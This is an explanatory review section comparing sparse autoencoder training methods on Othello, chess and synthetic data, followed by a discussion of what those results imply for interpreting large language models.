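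## Which training methods recover more

Researchers can use toy domains to compare training methods, because two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can reconstruct a model's activations equally well and still differ in how well they recover the known features. On Othello and chess models, SAEs recover more of the board when researchers modify the standard L1 penalty or limit what it affects. Other results depend on the domain. For example, TopK SAEs did best in a crowded synthetic test, but one researcher stopped using them on Othello because their latents were harder to interpret.

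### Moving from a sum to a count

The L1 penalty limits the sum of the latent activations, although the real aim is to limit how many latents are active. Karvonen and colleagues developed p-annealing, which starts with the sum and moves towards the count during training. At training step $s$, the penalty is

$$\lambda_s \sum_i f_i(x)^{p_s} .$$

With $p = 1$, this is the L1 penalty. As $p$ approaches 0, every positive activation contributes almost 1, so the sum approaches the number of active latents.

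Lowering $p$ affects strong and weak activations differently. Suppose a single latent would reconstruct its feature perfectly with an activation of $a$, so training minimises $(a - f)^2 + 0.1 f^p$. These are the best values of $f$:

| Activation for perfect reconstruction | Best value with $p = 1$ | Best value with $p = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |

The lower $p$ removes most of the shrinkage from the strong activation and turns the weak one off.

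Karvonen and colleagues keep $p$ at 1 for the first 10,000 of roughly 37,000 training steps, then lower it steadily to 0.2. They start at $p = 1$ because training with a low $p$ from the beginning got stuck in poor solutions in their early experiments. With $p$ below 1, the penalty rises extremely steeply just above zero, so a barely active latent tends to be pushed to zero even if it would be useful. The L1 penalty ($p = 1$) is convex and adds no local minima of this kind.

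Changing $p$ also changes the size of the sum, so they adjust $\lambda$ at every step:

$$\lambda_{s+1} = \lambda_s\, \frac{\sum f_i^{\,p_s}}{\sum f_i^{\,p_{s+1}}} ,$$

where both sums run over the latents in a set of recent batches. If the new $p$ would raise the sum from 50 to 55, for instance, $\lambda$ falls by a factor of 50/55 and the total penalty stays the same. With a fixed $\lambda$, the penalty was far too weak early in training, and the results were worse than with a constant $p$.

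p-annealing doesn't remove the incentive to combine squares. In the earlier example with c4 and d4, lowering $p$ to 0.2 leaves the penalty for two single-square latents at 2 but reduces the pair latent's penalty from 1.41 to 1.07. Any improvement in recovering single squares must therefore have another source, such as the removal of weak activations that make a latent less precise.

### Separating detection from strength

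Gated SAEs address shrinkage by changing the encoder. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) observed in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a standard encoder uses one number both to determine whether a latent is active and to estimate how strong its activation should be. Sparsity requires a penalty on whether latents are active, but a penalty on the strength estimate only makes that estimate too low.

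They therefore split the encoder into a gate and a magnitude. For latent $i$ with encoder direction $w_i$, the gate is

$$\pi_i = w_i \cdot (x - b_d) + b_i^{\text{gate}} ,$$

and the activation is

$$f_i = \begin{cases} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e^{r_i}\, w_i \cdot (x - b_d) + b_i^{\text{mag}}\big) & \text{if } \pi_i > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Both parts use the same direction, so each latent has only two extra parameters, a scale $r_i$ and a second bias. The result is equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder, whose activations stay at zero up to a threshold and then jump to a positive value.

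The jump helps when features interfere with each other. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1, and other features can add as much as 0.3 to the projection onto its direction. A standard latent needs a bias of $-0.3$ to stay at zero when the feature is absent, but this bias also reduces its activation to 0.7 when only that feature is present. A Gated latent can use 0.3 as its threshold and still output 1.

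Training the gate takes an extra step, because a yes-or-no decision has no useful gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues minimise three terms together:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_i) \;+\; \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{gate}}\|_2^2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty on the gates alone. The third is the error when the decoder reconstructs $x$ from the positive gate values, which trains the gates to open for useful latents. The decoder's weights are frozen for this third term, so it trains only the gates.

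For the gates, the last two terms amount to the standard SAE loss. A set of gates for pairs of squares therefore still has a lower penalty than a set for single squares, so Gated SAEs should be about as prone to combining squares as standard ones.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that Gated SAEs trained on language models with up to 7 billion parameters needed about half as many active latents as standard SAEs to reconstruct activations similarly well. Human raters found the two kinds of latent similarly easy to interpret, but the study was too small to show which was better.

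The sources disagree about how much extra compute Gated SAEs need. Karvonen and colleagues say they need 50 per cent more per forward pass, in both training and use. Rajamanoharan and colleagues say the 50 per cent applies to each training update, because the decoder has to run twice, and that a trained Gated SAE does not need much more compute to run than a standard one. Total training time usually rises by much less than 50 per cent, because much of it is spent producing or loading the language model's activations.

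### Results on chess and Othello

Karvonen and colleagues trained standard and Gated SAEs on both games, with and without p-annealing. In standard SAEs, p-annealing consistently improved coverage and the trade-off between sparsity and loss recovered. It also reduced shrinkage about as much as gating did.

The evidence supports using either p-annealing or Gated SAEs instead of a constant L1 penalty, but it does not establish that one is better than the other. Karvonen and colleagues say that the two methods have comparable coverage, but they also say that p-annealing clearly improves the board scores and that the usual measures miss this improvement. In chess, Gated SAEs had higher loss recovered than standard SAEs with p-annealing.

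SAEs with 8,192 latents also had better coverage and board reconstruction than those with 4,096 in both games. The two sizes did equally well on L0 and loss recovered, so those measures alone would not have shown the benefit of a larger dictionary.

Part of this gain could come from how the scores are calculated, since a larger dictionary has more candidates for the best latent, which coverage uses, and a larger number of precise latents to pool for board reconstruction. This could be tested for coverage by training two SAEs with 4,096 latents each from different initializations and scoring their combined latents. If their coverage matched that of a single SAE with 8,192 latents, the extra candidates would be enough to explain the gain in coverage.

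Sparsity also affected the board scores. For both games, scores were best near the bend in the curve of loss recovered against L0, beyond which allowing more active latents brings little improvement. Latents from these SAEs were also the easiest to interpret by hand. This is useful for language model research because researchers can find the bend without labels.

### Eight designs at similar sparsity

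A fair comparison between SAE designs has to control for sparsity. When Cao and colleagues trained SAEs on OthelloGPT with each design's default settings, the average number of active latents ranged from 33 to 1,808, so any difference in scores could have come from sparsity instead of the design.

They therefore compared eight SAE designs at a similar L0. To set the target, they found the SAE of each design with the best average of coverage, board reconstruction, loss recovered and explained variance. These eight SAEs had a mean L0 of 219, so they then picked the SAE of each design with the L0 closest to 219. All eight had 8,192 latents and read the residual stream at layer 5.

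The set included standard and Gated SAEs, each with and without p-annealing, and TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. The other two methods were SpaDE, which activates the latents whose stored example vectors are closest to the input, and a version of SpaDE that compares angles instead of distances.

Board reconstruction ranged from 0.464 to 0.938 across the SAEs. Cao and colleagues report this spread as a caution about how well the SAEs are matched, not as a ranking of the designs. Five of the SAEs came from Karvonen and colleagues, who trained on unscaled activations, and Cao and colleagues trained the other three on standardised activations, so the training recipe differs along with the design.

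The target also allows many active latents. Identifying 219 active features out of 8,192 takes about 1,600 dimensions by the rule of thumb from the synthetic tests, but OthelloGPT's residual stream has only 512. SAEs this dense can reconstruct the board well, but there is no theoretical reason to expect their latents to match the model's features.

### Detecting illegal moves without labels

Cao and colleagues also compared the designs by testing whether an SAE's latents make it easier to detect that a game contains an illegal move. This test doesn't depend on a list of board properties.

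Their detector measures how far the model's internal state moves from one turn to the next. If $z_t$ is the activation vector at move $t$, the step length is $d_t = \|z_t - z_{t-1}\|_2$. Typical step lengths change over a game, so they subtract the average for that move number in legal games and divide by the standard deviation. They then reverse the sign to get $g_t$, which is high when a step is unusually short. The final score compares the four moves from $t$ onwards with the four before it:

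$$S_t = \sqrt{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{i=0}^{3} g_{t+i} - \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} g_{t-i}\right).$$

A high score means the model's steps became shorter than usual after move $t$. The detector needs legal games as a reference but no examples of illegal moves.

To test it, they replaced one move in each of 500 games with an illegal move and left the later moves unchanged. For comparison, they replaced the same move with a different legal one. On the raw activations, the detector had an AUROC of 0.68. It worked better for moves to an empty square that trapped no disc (about 0.76) than for moves to an occupied square (about 0.60).

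When they measured the steps between latent activations instead, several SAEs beat the raw activations. The Gated SAE did best, with an AUROC of about 0.75. This is the highest of eight results on the same games, so it may be a slight overestimate. But a similar test comparing pairs of legal moves on 500 games had an uncertainty of only about ±0.03, so the gain of 0.07 over the raw activations is probably real.

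It is less clear what the gain implies about the latents. If an SAE's directions were perpendicular and its reconstructions exact, distances between latent activations would equal distances between the original vectors, and the detector would not improve. The improvement must therefore come from overlapping directions or from information the SAE leaves out, and either is possible without the latents matching the model's features. The linear probe for illegal moves was also far more accurate than the detector, with an AUROC of 0.94.

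### Training on the model's predictions

All the methods so far train an SAE to reconstruct activations. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, argued that this is the wrong goal. An SAE can use many of its latents to represent patterns that account for much of the activations but hardly affect the model's output.

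In end-to-end training, the SAE's output replaces the activations at one layer, and the rest of the model runs as usual with its weights frozen. The loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\, \|f(x)\|_1 ,$$

where $y$ is the model's original prediction, $\hat{y}$ is its prediction with the SAE in place, and $\phi$ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. The KL divergence measures how much the two predictions differ. Nothing in this loss requires the SAE to reproduce the activations themselves.

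The SAE could therefore reach the right prediction by giving later layers activations they would never normally receive. To discourage this, Braun and colleagues trained a second version that also minimises the squared difference between the original and altered activations in the later layers.

They ran their main tests on GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers. These are three SAEs that raised the model's loss by similar amounts:

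| Training goal | Active latents per token | Latents in use overall | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activations | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the predictions | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the predictions and later activations | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAEs needed at most about half as many active latents as the standard SAE to preserve the model's performance. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving the standard SAE more latents or more data did not noticeably close the gap. Results on a TinyStories model with 1 million parameters were qualitatively similar.

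Braun and colleagues found that SAEs trained only on the predictions learned inconsistent latents across training runs with different random starting points, which is a bad sign if the goal is to find the model's true features. These SAEs also changed the activations in later layers much more than standard SAEs did. In the second version, the errors in later layers were nearly as small as with a standard SAE.

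End-to-end training would not solve the wizard-and-wand problem, because the merged latent leaves the model's predictions unchanged and still has a lower sparsity penalty than separate latents. For the same reason, end-to-end training would not prevent latents for pairs of squares.

On OthelloGPT, scoring an end-to-end SAE against the board makes sense only in layers where editing the model's representation of the board changes its predicted moves. In the last two layers, these edits have no effect, so the SAE could discard the board without penalty. Low coverage would then be correct, because the model no longer uses this information.

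Zhang used end-to-end training for all of his Othello SAEs and did not train standard ones for comparison, so his results can't show whether the method recovers more features. He also found that the weight on his sparsity penalty had almost no effect. Only the penalty trained the activation thresholds, and the optimiser rescales each parameter's gradient, so the weight cancelled out. Each layer settled at its own number of active latents, from 23 in one layer to 256 in the last, which makes it hard to separate the effects of depth and sparsity in his results.

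### Whether to fix the number of active latents

Results conflict most clearly between domains for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active. In the crowded synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, only TopK recovered the equally common features. But Zhang reported that TopK severely harmed interpretability in early experiments on Othello, and he switched to JumpReLU, which failed the synthetic test.

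Zhang's explanation is that some positions need more latents than others. Simple positions early or late in the game contain little information, but a TopK SAE must still activate a fixed number of latents, which adds noise. His JumpReLU models used about 15 latents on simple positions and about 40 on complex mid-game ones.

The synthetic data suited TopK's fixed quota better, because about nine samples in ten had between 13 and 27 active features. But this can't fully explain TopK's success, because its recovery fell by more than half when some features were much rarer than others, even though the number of active features per sample varied about as much as before.

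Whether the number of active latents should vary in Othello depends on which features the model has. If the model has one feature for each square in each of its three states, exactly 64 are active in every position, and a quota of 64 would be ideal. If it has features only for discs, the number rises from 5 after the first move to as many as 64 at the end. The variation Zhang observed fits neither pattern, since it peaked in the middle of the game. It may reflect features for possible moves or for patterns of discs.

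Zhang gives no figures for his TopK experiments, so his result is weaker evidence than the synthetic one. His scoring method may also have put TopK at a disadvantage. He tested whether a rule could predict when a latent was active at all, so weak activations that only fill TopK's quota would count as errors. Coverage and board reconstruction can exclude these activations by using a higher threshold.

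TopK can also do well when inputs need different numbers of latents. Inputs from the English grammar vary in this way, yet TopK SAEs did far better on them than SAEs with an L1 penalty. Using a fixed number of latents can therefore do less harm than using an L1 penalty.

Researchers could settle much of this with a synthetic test that plants the same features in two datasets, with exactly 20 active on every sample in one and anywhere from 5 to 35 in the other. If Zhang is right, TopK should lose its advantage over JumpReLU and BatchTopK in the second dataset. If TopK keeps its advantage there, its success must come from how it trains.

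### Using board scores to choose an SAE

Researchers have also started to use labelled chess positions to decide which SAE to keep. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a chess model that predicts the move a human player of a given skill level would make. They wanted to know whether the model stops representing threats when it imitates a weak player, or still represents them without acting on them.

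The researchers trained JumpReLU SAEs with up to 16 times as many latents as dimensions. Because low reconstruction error doesn't show that an SAE has captured anything about chess, they labelled positions with 93 properties, including checks, open files and the locations of pieces. For each property they found the latent with the highest AUROC, and they kept the SAE with the best overall result. It had 16,384 latents, the largest size they tried, so a larger SAE might have scored higher.

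Jiao and colleagues then used the chosen SAE to change the model's play. They picked positions in which Maia-2 blunders when it imitates a weak player but finds the best move when it imitates a strong one. At the lowest skill levels, Maia-2 chose the best move 14 per cent of the time. Amplifying the latents most associated with the relevant threat raised this to 43 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for randomly chosen latents.

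This shows that the chosen dictionary contained latents that affect the model's moves, unlike the latents in the grammar experiments that matched a variable but changed nothing. It doesn't show that selecting by chess labels helped, because Jiao and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with the SAE that had the lowest reconstruction error. Selecting by labels also favours dictionaries that match the researchers' list of concepts, so a high score on a similar list afterwards would be weak evidence that the SAE had found the model's features.

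### Gains that appear in more than one domain

Few methods have results in every domain, and some of those results conflict:

| Change | Planted features | Board games | Stories and grammars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding too many active latents | Large gain in Bal's test | Best board scores at the bend in the curve | No clear comparison |
| Replacing or modifying the plain L1 penalty | TopK better than L1 in Bal's test | Gain from p-annealing and Gated SAEs | Large gain from TopK in grammars |
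| Enlarging the dictionary | Small gain in Plascencia's test | Gain on both board scores | General latents break up into specific ones |
| Training on nested prefixes (Matryoshka) | Gain on nested features, failure on crowded ones | Not in either Othello comparison | Gain on a TinyStories model |
| Training end to end | Not tested | No standard SAE for comparison | Fewer active latents for the same performance |

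Modifying or replacing the plain L1 penalty has the broadest support, with better feature recovery in synthetic data, board games and grammars, but no single alternative works best in every setting. A standard SAE can also succeed when features are uncrowded and the penalty is well chosen, as in the Conjecture test.

Choosing the right number of active latents may matter as much as choosing the design. In Bal's test, the same TopK design went from full recovery to very little when he allowed more active latents. Comparing designs at a single, badly chosen sparsity level could therefore produce a misleading ranking.

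Larger dictionaries help in two domains but cause problems in Othello. Matryoshka training might fix this, because a short prefix has too few latents to store many combinations of squares. As calculated earlier, single squares need 192 latents and pairs need 288. If the first 192 latents had to reconstruct the board on their own, one latent for each state of each square would do so exactly, but a complete set of pairs would not fit. Training a Matryoshka SAE on OthelloGPT with a 192-latent prefix would test whether latents for single squares reappear.

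## What the small-model results imply for large language models

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on large language models show several of the faults that researchers found in small domains. They can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features, their latents for general features fail to activate on some inputs where the feature is present, and linear probes usually outperform them when labels are available. Nobody knows whether they miss as large a share of the features as SAEs do in the toy tests.

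### The case for transfer

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their synthetic benchmark as a lower-bound test, because an SAE design that fails on data built to fit its assumptions is unlikely to work on a real model, whose activations may not fit them. No design recovered the benchmark's features perfectly, even though those features were linear. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore blame the designs and the way researchers train them, and they argue against the common defence that SAEs disappoint on language models because the features are not really linear.

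The argument works only for failures, and it requires the synthetic data to be no harder than real activations in other respects. The test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions probably doesn't meet this condition because its features overlap so much. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have a stronger case, because they estimate that the features in their benchmark overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how many features real networks have, how strongly those features correlate or how deep their hierarchies go, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include.

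They also point out that the benchmark reproduces patterns already seen in language models, such as higher recall and lower precision when more latents are allowed to be active. This is better evidence for transfer than the lower-bound argument alone, although a correct prediction of something not yet observed would have been more convincing.

### Where board games differ from text

Facts about an Othello board are far more common than most features of text. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial language model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and about 65 per cent of those in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The other 12 million or so were therefore active, on average, on at most one token in 40,000. An average disc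 property in Othello holds in 27 per cent of positions, about 10,000 times as often.

This difference affects the incentive to combine features. Latents for pairs of squares lower the sparsity penalty in every Othello position, because every square is always in some state. But if two unrelated features of text each occur on one token in 1,000, they occur together on only one in a million. A latent for the combination would almost never lower the penalty and would take the place of a latent for something else. SAEs trained on text should therefore be less prone to combining independent features than SAEs trained on Othello.

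Absorption is different because it does not depend on features being common. Every mention of the Golden Gate Bridge is a mention of a bridge, so the sparsity penalty is lower each time the specific latent fires and the general bridge latent stays off. Chanin and colleagues found that absorption carried over from artificial vectors to language models.

In the synthetic tests, SAEs also found common features but missed rare ones, a problem that tests on board games don't reveal. Templeton and colleagues found a systematic relationship between how often a concept occurs and how large a dictionary must be to have a latent for it, and they consider their own set of features incomplete. Results on Othello may therefore overstate how completely SAEs recover features.

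A toy model may also store information differently from a large language model. OthelloGPT has 512 dimensions, enough to give each of the 192 square states its own perpendicular direction, so it does not need superposition to represent the board. A language model probably does. Othello is therefore a good test of how an SAE divides up a dense, structured description, but a much weaker test of how it separates overlapping features.

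### Random dictionaries on real language models

If the usual scores show that an SAE has learned a model's features, an SAE that could not learn them should score much lower. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B and on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. They trained ordinary SAEs and three kinds of restricted SAE on 500 million tokens:

- With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values.
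- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- With a frozen encoder, the directions that determine when each latent activates stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

They compared the SAEs on reconstruction and on several tasks. In the probing task, they picked the single latent that best separated examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, and measured how accurately it classified new examples. In the editing task, they changed some latents to alter one fact, such as the country that Paris is in, and checked whether related facts, such as the language spoken there, stayed the same. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and about 160 active, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

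| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The researchers also had a language model describe 200 latents from each SAE and use the descriptions to predict which passages would activate each latent. The predictions were right 90 per cent of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88 per cent for the soft-frozen one.

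Korznikov and colleagues go too far in concluding that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. Their summary takes the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline is best on all of them. They also ran 30 significance tests per score, covering two designs and three layers across the two models. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 tests for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing.

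The editing score also has to be compared with about 0.5, the score expected from an edit that did nothing, because it averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving the others alone. The frozen decoder's 0.55 therefore shows almost no effect, while the trained SAE's 0.72 shows a real one. At layer 19, the trained and soft-frozen SAEs both scored only 0.51 and the other baselines about 0.49, so the test could hardly have distinguished a good dictionary from a bad one there.

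The soft-frozen decoder did about as well as the trained SAE at editing, but training could still move its random starting directions. Each could turn by up to 37 degrees, which keeps its cosine with the starting direction at 0.8 or above. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has essentially no chance of being within reach of any decoder direction, which rules out an exact match but not a partial one. A latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can end with a cosine of 0.6 with it, whereas the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09. The encoder was also free to learn. The soft-frozen SAE may therefore have learned approximate versions of real features, which would explain its good scores.

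Even so, the results weaken the scores as evidence that an autoencoder has found true features. A random dictionary of this size can explain much of the variance without containing any features. By the step-by-step calculation used earlier for synthetic data, 160 well-chosen random directions would explain about 73 per cent. Probing has a similar weakness because, with tens of thousands of latents, one will usually correlate with the concept by chance. The frozen decoder even scored higher on probing than the soft-frozen one, although it had less freedom to learn.

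Korznikov and colleagues say their findings criticise how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves. They do suggest, however, that TopK's success in their synthetic test was an artefact of the simple data, because frozen TopK SAEs were also competitive on Gemma 2 2B. That does not follow, because the Gemma scores do not measure feature recovery and so cannot show that TopK's advantage has disappeared. Running the same baselines on OthelloGPT would be more informative, since board reconstruction gives a partial check on feature recovery.

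### A known answer inside a language model

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) looked for a substitute for ground truth in a real language model, GPT-2 small. They chose a task whose mechanism other researchers had already worked out. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary".

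They described each prompt by three attributes, which are the name that appears once (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two comes first. For each value of an attribute, they computed a vector from labelled prompts. The vector for Mary as the name that appears once, for instance, is

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{the single name is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a],$$

where $a$ is the activation at one place in the model. The overall average plus one vector for each attribute then approximates the activation on any prompt. Subtracting $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and adding $u_{\text{Mike}}$ should make the model continue as if the prompt had mentioned Mike.

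This method partly addresses the objection that researchers choose the list of features. If the activations contain no linear trace of an attribute, its vectors shrink towards zero as the data grows. Makelov and colleagues also checked that the model could do the task using the approximations, that removing them harmed its performance, and that edits changed the intended attribute without disturbing the others. The other sets of attributes they tried did no better. But they acknowledge that they imposed the attributes, and that the model's own features might differ.

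They let each SAE swap one active latent for another and compared the result with running the model on a prompt that contained the new name. This test did not require a latent for each name, so it avoided penalising SAEs for using different units. They also measured how much of the activation each swap replaced, because an SAE with a separate latent for every complete prompt could otherwise pass by replacing everything at once. Latents for whole boards can get a perfect board reconstruction score in a similar way.

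The standard SAEs did markedly worse than the supervised vectors. Makelov and colleagues then tried newer designs and chose SAEs for editing more carefully. With these changes, Gated SAEs, and especially TopK SAEs, were competitive with the supervised vectors. An SAE with a frozen random decoder did significantly worse, consistent with its low editing score in Korznikov and colleagues' test.

This is the best evidence that an SAE can find useful units in a language model, but the setting is more like a board game than ordinary text. Every prompt has exactly one value for each of the three attributes. The successful SAEs were trained only on such prompts, and SAEs trained on general web text did worse. The TopK SAEs also had exactly three active latents, matching the number of attributes, which can't be arranged for open-ended text.

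### Whether repeated training finds the same features

Even without ground truth, researchers can check whether separate training runs agree. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their latents across runs. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE as a practically useful way to decompose activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

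Two successful SAE runs on the same model should overlap substantially, because SAEs in the synthetic tests found mostly the common features. If each run instead found a random 131,000 of a million features, the two would share only 13 per cent even if every latent were correct. High agreement would not prove success, because every run could learn the same merged latent.

TopK SAEs learned less consistent features across runs than SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. Korznikov and colleagues suggested after their synthetic test that TopK's strict limit on active features steers training towards the true features, and this result counts somewhat against that view.

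More data makes SAEs more consistent. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations with SAEs trained on 500 million. They paired up the latents one to one, and counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder directions both gave the same pairing with cosines above 0.7. These are the percentages for Gemma 2 2B:

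| Activations | BatchTopK, same pairing | BatchTopK, shared | L1 penalty, same pairing | L1 penalty, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67 | 2 | 76 | 28 |
| 25 million | 80 | 17 | 83 | 41 |
| 50 million | 83 | 29 | 85 | 47 |

After 25 million activations, reconstruction was already close to the full SAE's, but most latents still had no close match. Two latents paired without a high cosine similarity can have very little in common. In one pair with a moderate cosine, the latent from the small run responded to medical words, and its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a high cosine, both latents responded to comparative words such as "more".

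The two designs are not directly comparable, because some of the L1 SAEs had around 1,000 active latents, while the BatchTopK SAEs had 80 or 160. The effect of data is also hard to isolate. The paper describes using each activation once and keeping the number of training steps fixed, which cannot both be true if the batch size stays the same. If the smaller runs had fewer steps, some of their latents may not have finished training.

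The percentages may also overstate how reproducible the latents are. In two of the three published example pairs, the latent has the same number in both SAEs, which would be extremely unlikely unless both runs began with the same random weights. Korznikov and colleagues found that decoder directions stay fairly close to their starting values early in training, so part of the agreement could come from starting with the same weights.

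Ghosh and colleagues also describe work by Gerasimov and others that partly explains why some latents are unstable. These latents contribute little to reconstruction and lie in low-dimensional subspaces that do reappear between runs. SAEs from different runs may therefore recover the same subspace but different directions within it. If so, researchers could trust the subspace even where they shouldn't interpret the individual latents.

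### Whether the rankings of designs agree

*SAEBench* (2025) is a widely used benchmark for SAEs trained on language models. Its tests include probing with a few latents, absorption, automatic descriptions, editing facts and removing unwanted knowledge. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that several types of SAE rank in the same order on their synthetic data as on SAEBench. They report that on SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs do well despite poor reconstruction, matching pursuit SAEs do poorly despite good reconstruction, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs are nearly equal.

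Matryoshka SAEs did well on *SAEBench* but failed the crowded synthetic test, so the benchmark results agree less well with those from the other toy domains. Some of their success on *SAEBench* is unsurprising, because one of its tests measures absorption, the fault that Matryoshka training is designed to reduce.

The language model ranking is not a reliable standard for judging the toy domains either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that *SAEBench* scores vary substantially between runs, which makes small differences hard to detect. Ghosh and colleagues found that several scores hardly change or get worse when an SAE trains on up to 100 times as much data, although its latents become more reproducible. The two rankings could therefore agree even if neither tracks feature recovery.

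### What SAEs are good for

Researchers can test whether an SAE is useful even if they cannot tell whether it has found the true features. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used for training. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also require little compute. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

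Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They studied conditions that make a concept hard to detect, where they expected SAE latents to help. SAEs sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent gain. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warned that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is on such tasks.

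Linear probes also beat SAEs in the toy domains, including Othello, chess and synthetic vectors whose features really were linear. A probe learns from labels for the property being tested, while an SAE has to divide its latents among everything in the activations. Even a fairly good SAE could therefore be expected to give the negative results seen on language models, so those results don't show that its latents fail to match the model's features.

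Peng and colleagues build on this distinction in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), a different paper from the *Position* on consistency between training runs. They argue that the negative results come from tasks where researchers had already specified the concept, such as detecting a given property or removing knowledge related to biosecurity. They argue that SAEs may be poor at these tasks and still be powerful tools for finding concepts nobody had thought of, such as biases in a model's outputs or predictors of health outcomes.

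An SAE's flaws matter less when researchers use it for discovery, because it can miss many features and still lead them to a valuable one. If a latent leads researchers to suspect that a phrase in medical notes predicts recovery, they can test the idea on new patients, whether or not the latent matches a feature of the language model. Variation in latents between runs would also matter less, since each run could give researchers new ideas.

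The small-model results matter more when researchers use an SAE to learn about the model itself. For example, failing to find a latent for deception is weak evidence that the model has no such feature, because SAEs missed many features in small models even when researchers knew which ones to look for. Finding such a latent would not show that the model deceives, either. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception and power-seeking, but warned against reading too much into their existence, because a model can represent lying without lying itself.

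Some evidence also counts against the claim that SAEs are especially good at discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues first thought SAEs were promising for identifying spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, which is closer to discovery than to acting on a known concept, but they then got similar results with simple methods. Tests of discovery should therefore compare SAEs with strong baselines too.

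Board games could provide such a test. Researchers could train a model on a game with an altered rule, as in *MetaOthello*, and ask people who don't know the rule to work it out. One group would see the SAE's latents, and another would see only the game transcripts and the results of simple searches. The researchers would know the rule, so they could check the answers. If the first group found the rule more often, the SAE would have helped people discover something they did not know.
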